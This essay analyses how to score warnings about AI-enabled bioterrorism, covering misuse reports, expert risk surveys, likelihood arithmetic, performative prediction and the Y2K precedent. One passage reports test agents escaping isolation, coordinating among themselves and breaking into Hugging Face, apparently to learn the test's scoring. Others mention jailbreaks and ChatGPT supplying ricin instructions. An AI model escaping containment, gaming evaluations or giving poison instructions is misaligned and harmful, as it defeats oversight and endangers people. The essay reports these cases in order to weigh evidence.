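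*Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026) reports that a federal grand jury indicted an Ohio man for possessing ricin, a poison from castor beans. The headline and one of the charges both include the words "biological weapon", but the charges concern possession. Neither depends on where the man learned about ricin, so a court could reach a verdict without establishing whether he had used AI. People also obtained ricin long before chatbots existed. The timeline in CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) starts in 1978, when an assassin in London shot the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov with a ricin-tipped dart.

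### The public record

Nobody has publicly tied an attack to AI, but there is evidence that people have sought its help. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes five biological cases. In one, researchers wanted help with a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. They planned to do the work at a military institute. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The other three concerned poxviruses, venoms and toxins.

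Anthropic banned the accounts. It described the people involved as working scientists and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Research of this kind can lead to vaccines as well as weapons. The company took the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers were evading its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats".

Others described the same cases more strongly. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, wrote of "several potential plots". He quoted Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who had reviewed the findings before release, calling the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Yet Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. Anthropic had also found roughly 35 research efforts in 30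 days of activity linked to adversarial states, and said most were ordinary civilian science. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported about 35 efforts "with potentially concerning activity". A scorer who relied on her article could count all 35 as suspicious, though Anthropic had said that of only some.

Even on Weber's reading, the cases fit Amodei's forecast poorly. Amodei warned that more people would gain the technical means to attack, but trained virologists at state institutes largely had those means already. Anthropic judged that its models had given the bird-flu researcher mainly clerical help.

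Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes amateurs who asked ChatGPT in early 2026 how to spread pathogens through the air or make a measles outbreak resistant to the vaccine. Another user asked about ricin and mentioned killing his parents. ChatGPT gave instructions. OpenAI banned the accounts but didn't alert the authorities, and no federal law required it to. People familiar with such exchanges at several AI companies couldn't tell whether users were making real attempts or testing what the chatbots would say.

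This record can't be close to complete. Anthropic believes that no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its own platform for biological weapons. If so, the lack of published cases before September 2026 is partly due to companies not disclosing what they saw. Companies also see only what happens on their own platforms, and the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with it on their own computers. Governments may know of cases they haven't disclosed.

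Some attempts take years to surface. CNN's timeline includes an Ohio man whose ricin was found in 2011, in a coffee can in his foreclosed house. He admitted making it ten years earlier. A large attack would at least show up as an outbreak, but people might not recognise it as an attack. Anthropic points out that a deliberate release of chikungunya, which circulates naturally, would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak.

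A scorer can therefore say with some confidence that no known attack of the size Amodei feared has happened, but with much less confidence that nobody has tried.

### What experts expected

To learn anything from the absence of an attack, a scorer needs to know how likely an attack was. The best-known estimates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. The survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article reposted by Wish Pittsburgh.

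The participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%. The participants then repeated the estimate for thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained some biological capability by early 2026. For the scenario in which AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times as high. The skilled forecasters gave similar answers.

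In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert's estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% with two safeguards described in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. First, developers would keep their leading models closed, so that nobody could download them, and defend them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. Second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders.

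| Scenario | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No AI capability specified | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

These numbers are uncertain. Oddly, a written test result raised the median more than a scenario where half of all non-experts could make influenza, though the second would be far more alarming. Perhaps the experts took a high test score to mean that AI could help with many viruses, or the medians are too rough to rank the two. The panel also included people from biosecurity think tanks and AI-biosecurity workshops, who may worry more than other biologists do.

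Most of the experts surveyed thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. Taken literally, their answers imply that the risk had already risen to 1.5%. But people who misjudged AI's progress by at least five years may also have estimated the risk too high or too low.

The institute's later survey better shows how much forecasters disagreed. Parry and colleagues report that the median of its 77 forecasters was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. After 65 of them learned that AI hadn't clearly helped novices in the laboratory, the median fell to 0.2%, though nearly half left their estimates unchanged. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the forecasters would raise their estimate to 0.7%. The survey counted accidents as well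 as attacks as "human-caused", so part of the 0.3% reflects risks that Amodei's warning didn't cover.

Righetti (2025) made a narrower estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considering only epidemics started by lone attackers or very small groups. He broke an attack into stages, such as how many people could make a virus, how many would try, and how often an attack would "take off" into an epidemic. He estimated the yearly risk at 0.15%, or 1.0% if AI coached people through both the laboratory work and the attack plan and nobody added further safeguards. His 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. The median estimates from eleven reviewers were 0.1% and 0.6%. Righetti's results resemble the institute's, but he used data from a forecasting survey and the institute helped him run one, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings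 would be.

### What three quiet years prove

Suppose one person thinks the yearly risk is 0.3% and another thinks AI has raised it to 1.5%. Three years then pass without an epidemic of this kind. If the first person is right, the chance of that is 0.997 × 0.997 × 0.997, or 0.991. If the second is right, it is 0.985 × 0.985 × 0.985, or 0.956.

The likelihood ratio is 0.956/0.991, or about 0.96. For someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely, three years without the harm should lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 49%.

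Each further year without the harm multiplies the ratio by about 0.988. Reaching odds of ten to one against the higher risk would take about 190 such years, which is into the 23rd century.

Even this overstates what has been learned since July 2023, because AI could raise the risk only once it had the capability. If it gained the capability in April 2025, when o3 matched the virologists, the higher risk has applied for about a year and a half, and the ratio is 0.98. If it gained it in mid-2026, as the developers' firmer declarations suggest, the ratio is above 0.99. Safeguards make the question even harder to settle. If they hold the risk at 0.4%, it would take about 2,300 years without the harm for the evidence to favor 0.3% over 0.4% by ten to one.

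The absence of an attack is almost no evidence against Amodei's warning, because three years without one was by far the most likely result whether or not AI had raised the risk. For the same reason, his supporters can't use it to show that the danger was real and that something held it back.

The absence of a rare catastrophe can be very weak evidence, but an epidemic would have been much more informative. The chance of at least one epidemic in three years is 4.4% at the higher risk and 0.9% at the lower, so an epidemic would have favoured the higher risk by about five to one. The evidence would have been stronger still if investigators had also shown that AI gave the attackers something essential.

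This arithmetic protects only warnings that claim a low yearly risk. Warnings that claim a higher risk can fail much sooner, as these figures show. Each row compares a claimed risk with 0.3%.

| Yearly risk claimed | Chance of three quiet years | Likelihood ratio | Quiet years needed for ten to one against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.956 | 0.96 | about 190 |
| 5% | 0.857 | 0.87 | about 48 |
| 20% | 0.512 | 0.52 | about 10 |
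| 50% | 0.125 | 0.13 | between 3 and 4 |

Amodei gave no yearly figure for attacks, so nobody can place him in a row with confidence. A listener who took his spoken opening to mean that large attacks were probable would put him near the bottom, where the years without a large attack count heavily against him, but his written statement doesn't support that reading.

### Harm that followed capability: cyber

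Computer attacks, unlike biological ones, happen every day, so if AI helped attackers, evidence should appear within months. A long absence of such evidence would suggest that AI was not helping them much. An attacker's AI can also carry out much of the work on servers where the developer may see it, whereas the hardest steps of a biological attack take place in a laboratory that no AI company can observe.

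Evidence appeared in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a group it suspected of working for the Chinese state had used Claude to run much of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The group had broken into a small number of them. By September 2026 Anthropic reported that the same method had spread to "every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals. In one case, criminals whom Anthropic suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions on their own, did nearly all the work.

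These cases are the kind of harm that people had warned of, since the attackers used AI to do what had previously taken more skill and labour. Whether the harm was large enough to confirm a warning depends on what the warning said. The cases give good support to a warning that AI would make spying and data theft easier and more common. McPhillips reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told CNN in September 2026 that AI could hack critical infrastructure. Stolen data doesn't confirm a warning about failing power stations, although it may make one more plausible.

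AI's share of the damage is also uncertain. Anthropic acknowledges that criminals were breaking into networks and selling what they found before AI. It says AI has increased the scale and severity of these crimes, but it had no comparison group of similar criminals without AI. Anthropic is also an interested party, as it is when it declares danger levels.

The Hugging Face breach was a different kind of event. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when, between July 11 and 13, 2026, they broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. An investigation published that August by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how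 the test's scoring system worked.

No criminal or spy asked for this attack, so it can't count towards a warning that bad people will misuse AI. It fits warnings that AI systems will act outside their developers' control, because a company suffered a real break-in that nobody had ordered. But the most serious versions of that warning concern humanity permanently losing control of AI. This was a breach of one company, and OpenAI later moved to contain it, so it supports part of the mechanism behind those warnings but is much weaker evidence for the final outcome.

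None of this makes Amodei's biological warning more accurate, because a hacker needs only a computer, while someone making a virus also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The cyber cases do weaken the general objection that people won't bother to use dangerous AI capabilities once they have them.

### Smaller harms and near misses

Violence involving chatbots has also occurred. Before a student killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025, he asked ChatGPT about weapons, ammunition, and when and where he could cause the most casualties. AFP's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) attributes this to evidence gathered by Florida's attorney general, who opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. The company denies responsibility. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* cites at least five cases worldwide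 in which lone extremists consulted chatbots before attacks. In August 2026, Montreal police arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI, according to the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*.

These are serious events, and someone who had warned that chatbots would help violent people plan attacks could reasonably cite them, but they don't count towards a warning about biological weapons. It is also hard to establish that chatbots caused them, since people planned shootings long before they could ask a chatbot for help.

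A lawsuit in California is closer in kind but has weaker evidence. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports a man's allegation that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him with a toxic plant. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for insufficient evidence. Even if every allegation were true, a plot against one person at home would be far from a large-scale biological attack.

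Near misses are more useful, at least in principle, because attempts happen more often than the harm itself, so their absence is informative sooner. A near miss is an attempt that could have caused the predicted harm but failed because of luck, a mistake or somebody's intervention. Righetti assumes that only about one in five attacks would become an epidemic. If so, his yearly figures of 0.15% and 1.0% for epidemics become about 0.75% and 5% for attacks. About 53 years without an attack would then favor the lower figure by ten to one, compared with about 270 years without an epidemic. This calculation is a crude use of his medians.

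The gain depends on people noticing failed attacks. It can also disappear if the scorer counts near misses too generously. A company that watches its users more closely will ban more of them, and a supporter of the warning could present each ban as a disaster averted. A critic, on the other hand, could dismiss every failed plot on the grounds that the plotters were incompetent.

Attempts therefore belong in a separate tally, with criteria set in advance. An attempt should count only if there is evidence that the person meant to cause harm, that AI supplied something the person lacked, and that the attempt could have grown to the size in the warning. Based on what is public, Anthropic's five cases would fail on intent. The ChatGPT user who asked about ricin and mentioned his parents comes closer on intent, but the news summary contains no evidence that he made anything, and a family poisoning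 would be smaller than the harm in the warning. Under these criteria, the tally for Amodei's warning is zero, although the true number might be higher because the record has gaps.

### When "not yet" stops being a fair defence

Psychologists who study forecasters have found that they often defend failed predictions by saying "It hasn't happened yet." This can be a reasonable reply or an excuse, depending on what the forecaster said about timing.

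Amodei named a period for the capability to arrive. If no model could supply all the missing pieces by July 2026, the forecast was wrong, even if a later model could. If a model could do so in early 2027, a scorer should record that he had the direction right and the date slightly wrong. The scorer can't replace his written dates with the looser ones he gave the senators just because the written ones have passed.

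He gave no time frame for attacks, so "not yet" is a fair defence for now, but a supporter who uses it should also state the yearly risk they have in mind. At 1.5%, they can keep saying it for decades, but they have to accept that an attack was never likely in any particular year. At 20%, the defence becomes hard to sustain after about ten years without an attack. It isn't fair to use the higher figure to draw attention to the warning and the lower one to explain why no attack has happened.

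A forecast's deadline can pass without settling whether the event occurred. Righetti notes that experts in a 2005 survey led by Senator Richard Lugar put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. In 2007, insurgents in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine. A scorer who counts those bombings would say the event happened, while one who expected a mass-casualty attack on a Western city would say it didn't. Their disagreement wouldn't affect the Brier score, because a 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not the event happens.

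One expired forecast of this sort is weak evidence that the forecaster overestimated the risk, but the evidence gets stronger if the forecast is repeatedly renewed and the harm still doesn't occur. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance of an attack in the next five years, sees none, and repeats the forecast every five years. If the 50% estimate had been right each time, the chance of four consecutive periods without an attack would be one in sixteen. Scorers should score each renewal separately and keep the earlier misses on the record.

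Amodei's supporters could avoid this problem by naming events they expect to see well before a catastrophe. One might be a criminal case in which chat records show that AI supplied a step the defendant couldn't find elsewhere. If they predicted at least one case like this by the end of 2030 and none came to light, they would have to lower their estimate of the danger or explain why such a case would have stayed secret.

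## When a warning changes the outcome it predicts

People who score a forecast against what happened usually assume that the forecast didn't affect events. That assumption is safe for an astronomer predicting an eclipse, but it may not hold for Amodei, who testified to get companies and legislators to act. If they acted and the risk fell, his forecast could have been right when he wrote it and then turned out wrong because his testimony changed the outcome.

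Social scientists worked on this problem long before AI. *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) reports that in 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton included public predictions among the sources of unexpected outcomes. He called a self-defeating prediction a "suicidal prophecy". Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) described the more famous opposite, a false belief that leads people to make it true. His example, recounted in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), was an imaginary bank that fails because depositors hear it is failing and withdraw their money.

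A warning about AI could make the predicted harm less likely by leading developers to add safeguards, or more likely by giving an attacker an idea. Amodei hoped for safeguards, so the self-defeating case, where the warning prevents the harm it predicts, matters most for scoring him.

Economists asked whether a public forecast could be right if people react to it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that such reactions make accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani disagreed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election polls the same year. Suppose an economist has privately worked out next year's price for a crop. If she publishes it, farmers change what they plant and the price moves. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that, under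 certain conditions, she can publish a different figure that will be right once farmers have reacted to it.

### A warning that can come out right

Suppose an engineer thinks a river has a 50% chance of flooding a town this spring. Residents fill sandbags in response to her warning, and more of them help if she announces a higher probability. If she announces probability p, the risk falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8p). The risk stays at 50% if she announces 0%, because nobody helps, and falls to 10% if she announces 100%, because everybody does.

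If she announces the natural figure, 50%, the town's sandbags cut the risk to 30%, so her figure is too high. If she announces 30%, fewer people turn out and the risk is 38%. A figure p that stays right after she announces it has to satisfy p = 0.5 × (1 − 0.8p), which gives p = 0.5/1.4, or about 36%. Mathematicians call such a figure a fixed point.

Grunberg and Modigliani's main condition was that the response be continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump. In the engineer's case, the actual risk can't be below an announcement of 0% or above one of 100%. If the risk never jumps as she raises her announcement from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point. The economists used a theorem that extends this reasoning to many quantities at once.

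Even when a correct figure exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster has to know exactly how people will respond, including how much they will believe her. If the residents respond only half as strongly, the risk becomes 0.5 × (1 − 0.4p) and the correct figure to announce is about 42%.

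She could also find the figure by trial and error. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of recent research, describes repeatedly fitting a forecast and seeing how the world shifts in response. If the engineer announced each spring the risk that had applied the spring before, her forecast would go from 50% to 30%, 38%, 35% and 36%, and then stay there. This method needs many similar cases and a good measurement of the risk in each, which someone warning of a first AI-assisted biological attack doesn't have.

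### A warning that can't

Now suppose sandbags are useless and the town needs a flood barrier, which only the council can put up. The council acts if the announced risk is at least 40%. The barrier cuts the risk from 50% to 10%.

The engineer can't announce a correct figure, because the actual risk drops from 50% to 10% when her announcement passes 40%. If she announces 50%, the council puts up the barrier and the risk is 10%. If she announces 10%, the council does nothing and the risk is 50%. Any other figure is also wrong, because the actual risk is always either 50% or 10%.

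Many responses to AI warnings are all-or-nothing, like the council's vote, rather than gradual, like the residents' sandbagging. A legislature passes a law or doesn't, and a developer decides that a model has reached a danger level or hasn't. Sandbagging also moves in steps, since people come in whole numbers, but when thousands of residents each make a small difference, the steps are so small that an announced forecast can be right to within a rounding error. The forecast can miss badly when the response depends on a single council vote.

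If the engineer is uncertain about the council's threshold, she can announce a risk that matches her own beliefs. Suppose she thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 30% to 50%. The risk she expects then falls smoothly as the figure she announces rises, and the two are equal at about 37%. Her announcement still won't match the risk after the vote, which will be either 50% or 10%.

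Perdomo also proves that a forecaster who randomises can always be calibrated, even if the response jumps. A calibrated forecaster's 40% forecasts come true about 40% of the time. In the council's town, the engineer could announce 40% in one spring out of four and 39.9% in the other three. The river would flood in 10% of the springs with a barrier and 50% of those without, for an average of 40%. Her record would look excellent, although the risk was never close to 40% and the town had no barrier in three springs out of four. Perdomo stresses that such calibrated forecasts can be very poor.

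### The preparedness paradox

If the council puts up the barrier, the town will probably stay dry, and residents may conclude that a flood was never likely. This is the preparedness paradox, in which effective preparation makes a danger look smaller than it was. It can lead people to build houses behind a levee because the land hasn't flooded, or to stop paying for protection that seems unnecessary. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a similar example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and then looks wrong largely because of them.

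A likelihood ratio shows how much evidence the barrier removes. Suppose a sceptic thought the risk of a flood was 5%, with or without a barrier. If the council had done nothing, the engineer would have put the probability of a dry spring at 50%, and the sceptic would have put it at 95%. The ratio is 0.53, so a dry spring would have been moderate evidence against the engineer. With the barrier up, the probabilities are 90% and 95%, and the ratio is 0.95, so a dry spring is almost no evidence about who was right.

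So the dry spring proves neither that she exaggerated nor that the barrier saved the residents. The paradox explains why a quiet outcome is weak evidence after people have prepared, but it doesn't show that there was anything to prepare for.

### How the score rewards a false number

Suppose a scorer ignores this and gives the engineer an ordinary Brier score, where lower is better. If she announces 40%, the barrier goes up, the risk is 10%, and her expected score is 0.1 × 0.6² + 0.9 × 0.4², or 0.18. If she announces just under 40%, there is no barrier, the risk is 50%, and her expected score is about 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.4², or 0.26.

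Announcing 40% gives the best score, so an engineer who wants that score will announce four times the risk the town faces after the announcement.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the standard way to divide the score into two parts. The first is the squared gap between the announced and the actual probability. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when the actual probability is 50%.

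| Announced | Actual risk | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Just under 40% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Forecasters normally can't make an outcome more predictable, so they can improve their expected score only by being accurate. The engineer can, because announcing 40% gets the barrier built, which makes a flood much easier to predict. A reader commenting on the forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* noted that a forecaster gains both from being accurate and from making the outcome more predictable.

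Dropping the unpredictability penalty and scoring accuracy alone would require a separate estimate of accuracy. Boeken and colleagues show how to make one, but their method needs at least two outcomes under each condition, which a one-off catastrophe can't provide. In the council's town, scoring accuracy alone would also favor an announcement of just under 40%, which is the most accurate but leaves the town without a barrier. Residents who want their houses to stay dry would prefer a different announcement.

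Computer scientists now call forecasts that influence their own outcomes "performative". *Performative Prediction* (2020), which set out the modern framework, distinguishes two goals for a forecaster. A stable forecast is the best one for the world it has brought about. An optimal forecast gets the best score when each possible forecast's influence on the outcome is taken into account. The two can differ only when forecasts influence outcomes.

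Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked how often the best-scoring forecast differs from the honest one when a forecaster states probabilities that can affect the outcome. A scoring rule, such as the Brier score, is strictly proper if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts can't affect events. The researchers proved that for every strictly proper rule there are situations where an honest, self-consistent forecast exists but a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest.

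This happens even with the sandbags, where the risk changes gradually with the announcement. The honest announcement is about 36%, with an expected score of 0.230. Announcing 39% gets a slightly better score, 0.228, because it brings out a few more residents and lowers the risk to 34%. The distortion here is small. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen influence, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average distance of 0.10 between the announced and actual probabilities.

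For yes-or-no events, specially designed scoring rules can make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one, provided that the event's probability responds continuously to the forecast and the maximum strength of that response is known. But the reward for accuracy must then vary enormously with the forecast. An error near 67% might cost a forecaster millions of dollars, while the same error near 50% might cost a few cents. For events with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee this closeness.

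Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise found that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model. A good score, calculated in the ordinary way, therefore doesn't prove that an influential warning was accurate. These results don't show that people who warn about AI choose their words to improve a Brier score, and most of them never receive one.

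### Two forecasts instead of one

The engineer can avoid this problem by giving the council two figures, 50% without the barrier and 10% with it. Both stay correct whatever the council decides. Once it has decided, a scorer uses only the figure that matches the decision.

Boeken and colleagues use a similar example with Covid-19. In their simplified version, a forecast of many cases makes policymakers impose social distancing, which prevents the cases, and a forecast of few cases makes them relax, which brings the cases back. No single prediction of case numbers can be correct, but the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is. They also mention that Covid forecasters looked only a short way ahead, so that new public health measures wouldn't have time to affect the results. That approach is less useful for a danger that develops over years.

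The two-forecast method is reliable only if the announcement affects the outcome through the stated condition alone. If residents also fill sandbags when they hear the engineer, and sandbags help, then her 50% forecast for "without the barrier" is wrong again. She would have to include the sandbags in the condition. Similarly, a warning about AI might prompt DNA suppliers to check their customers more carefully, and a forecast whose condition mentions only chatbot refusals would miss the effect of those checks.

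A hidden common cause can also mislead the scorer. If the council puts up barriers mainly in very wet years, floods may be more common with barriers than without them, even though barriers help. AI developers tend to put their strongest protections on their most capable models, so a simple comparison of protected and unprotected models could also make helpful protections look harmful.

In his written testimony, Amodei gave a forecast only for the case without appropriate guardrails. If a scorer decides that the guardrails were appropriate, no forecast applies to what users of the protected systems could do. His testimony would have been easier to score and harder to misquote if he had also said how much danger he expected to remain with such guardrails in place.

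### The forecast nobody can check

The weakness of the pair is that only one of its two forecasts can be tested. Suppose the engineer tells the council that the risk is 90% without the barrier and 10% with it. The council puts up the barrier, and the scorer uses the 10% figure. Her expected score is 0.09, the same as if she had said 50% and 10%, so exaggerating the no-barrier risk does not affect her score.

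Exaggerating can even improve the forecaster's expected score, where lower is better. If the barrier is expensive, the council might demand that it reduce the risk by at least 60 percentage points. With honest figures the reduction is 40 points, so the council refuses and her expected score is 0.25. With exaggerated figures the council builds the barrier and her expected score is 0.09.

In that case the false figure at least protects the town. Boeken and colleagues give an example, adapted from Othman and Sandholm (2010), in which a false forecast does harm. A decision-maker has two options, which will succeed with probabilities of 50% and 25%, and picks whichever the forecaster rates higher. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely rates the better option at 20% gets about 0.19, because the decision-maker then takes the worse option, whose result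 is easier to predict. The better option is never tried, so nobody finds out that the 20% was false.

One fix is to reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, which removes the reason to steer the decision-maker towards a worse option. But Boeken and colleagues show that when the decision-maker simply follows the forecast, a forecaster can be dishonest about the rejected option and still get the best score under any scoring rule.

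Research on decision markets offers a more complete answer. In a decision market, people forecast what would happen under each option, and the decision-maker uses the forecasts to choose one. Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed that the decision-maker should sometimes choose at random, so that every option has some chance of being chosen. The scorer then divides the score for each forecast about the chosen option by the probability that the decision-maker would choose it.

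Suppose the council puts up the barrier with 95% probability and leaves it down with 5%. If it leaves the barrier down, the engineer's "without" score counts 20 times, because 1/0.05 is 20. A 5% chance of a score that counts 20 times has the same average effect as a score that is sure to count once. Exaggerating from 50% to 90% now raises her expected penalty on that forecast from 0.25 to 0.41. She again minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her true estimate, even for the option the council will probably reject.

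The drawback is that the council deliberately leaves the town unprotected one time in twenty, which raises the overall risk of a flood from 10% to 12%. That might be tolerable when choosing between two website designs or advertising campaigns, but not when the harm is mass death, because some people would die to keep the scores honest.

Lifting safeguards at random would also teach very little about rare catastrophes. The expert survey's median estimates of the annual risk of an epidemic were 1.25% without its two safeguards and 0.4% with them. If governments lifted those safeguards in a random 5% of years, they would wait 20 years on average for one unprotected year. Even if the experts were right, that year would pass without an epidemic almost 99 times in 100. The policy would add more than 40 expected deaths a year, even assuming only 100,000 deaths per epidemic.

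Reducing the 5% to one in a thousand would make the policy safer, but a single score would then count a thousand times and outweigh all the others. Forecasters would also have to believe that a government would remove its protection when the random draw required it. If they expected it to back out, they could go back to exaggerating.

Researchers can test part of the "without safeguards" forecast while keeping the public protected by repeating the 2025 laboratory trial, in which novices used models without safety filters. Such a trial can test capabilities, but it can't measure how many people would attack.

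### A warning written as a pair

Someone who wanted to renew Amodei's warning on January 1, 2027, could start by defining the safeguards. They might require that, by January 1, 2028, every model scoring above 50% on the Virology Capabilities Test filters dangerous biological requests and is not available for download. They might also require laws in the United States, the European Union and China that make sellers of synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. A panel named in the warning would decide on that date whether the safeguards were in place, and if any part was missing, the whole condition would count as not met.

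The warning could then make these forecasts. The probabilities are invented.

| Event | Deadline | If the safeguards are in place | If they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a large laboratory trial, AI with its safeguards off at least doubles the share of novices who complete all the core tasks | End of 2028 | 50% | 50% |
| A court finds that AI gave someone planning a biological attack a step they couldn't find elsewhere | End of 2029 | 10% | 35% |
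| A biological attack with such help kills at least 500 people | End of 2031 | 1% | 5% |

The trial and the court case are early indicators. The trial has the same probability in both columns because the researchers switch the safeguards off either way. If nobody runs a trial, that forecast is void.

The panel's decision on January 1, 2028 would determine which column a scorer uses. If the safeguards aren't in place and no such court case appears by the end of 2029, the 35% forecast would score about 0.12, while an 80% forecast made for dramatic effect would score 0.64. If the safeguards are in place, nobody can check the 35% or the 5%. The trial still limits exaggeration somewhat, because a person who claims that unprotected models are extremely dangerous should also expect them to help novices in a laboratory. If the trial found no doubling, a 90% forecast that it would find one would score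 0.81.

The warner should also state in advance how the trial's result would change the forecast of an attack. A doubling might raise the 5% to 8%, and a failure to find one might lower it to 2%. These average 5%, as they must if the trial is equally likely to go either way. A warner who would raise the forecast after a doubling but not lower it after a failure started with too low a number.

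## How other fields score warnings that were acted on

Once people have acted on a warning, nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't. Researchers in computing, atmospheric science and public health have tried to estimate it, and some of their methods give much firmer answers than others.

### The year 2000 fault

Early programmers saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, so 1998 became 98. On January 1, 2000, their programs might read 00 as 1900. In the late 1990s, many people warned that this fault, known as Y2K or the millennium bug, could make computers fail worldwide at once, including the small ones built into lifts and air navigation systems. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US response, later said experts had persuaded him that without further repairs "the world as we knew it would end".

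Governments and companies spent heavily on Y2K repairs. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, cites estimates of A$12 billion for Australia and up to US$500 billion worldwide. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had doubted the danger before 2000, suspected that even the Australian figure was too high. When 2000 arrived, the worst failure reported in Australia or New Zealand in the first hour was a bus ticket machine that stamped the wrong date.

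The lack of Y2K breakdowns at New Year fits a harmless fault just as well as a successful repair, which is another example of the preparedness paradox. Supporters of the repairs took it as proof that the money had been well spent, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

Quiggin looked at places that had done much less. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Most campaigners thought they repaired too few. Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely. Taskforce 2000, a British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year, and the US and Australian governments planned to evacuate most embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Computers in these countries kept working, though an Australian government report later noted that a Slovenian weekly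 magazine had printed the wrong date. Small businesses and schools that had made no repairs also reopened in January with few problems.

This comparison is far more informative than the quiet New Year in Australia, where both sides expected few failures after the repairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fault gave each of ten unprepared countries a 50% chance of a serious breakdown. If their outcomes were independent, all ten would avoid one only one time in 1,024. If the fault was harmless, all ten would certainly avoid one, so the evidence would favour "harmless" by about a thousand to one. The true ratio must be much lower, because the countries ran similar software and would tend to have the same outcome. If they always had the same outcome, the ratio would be only two to one.

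Defenders of the repairs replied that the low spenders had fewer computers and so were less exposed. Quiggin calls this absurd for Italy, and adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble, since the fault was mainly in old programs. The defenders' better reply was that low spenders had "piggybacked" on information and resources that Americans had developed. Quiggin answers that if the danger required people to check vast numbers of individual devices, Italians would still have had to check their own, even with American information. He also argues that if piggybacking worked, Australia should have tried it too.

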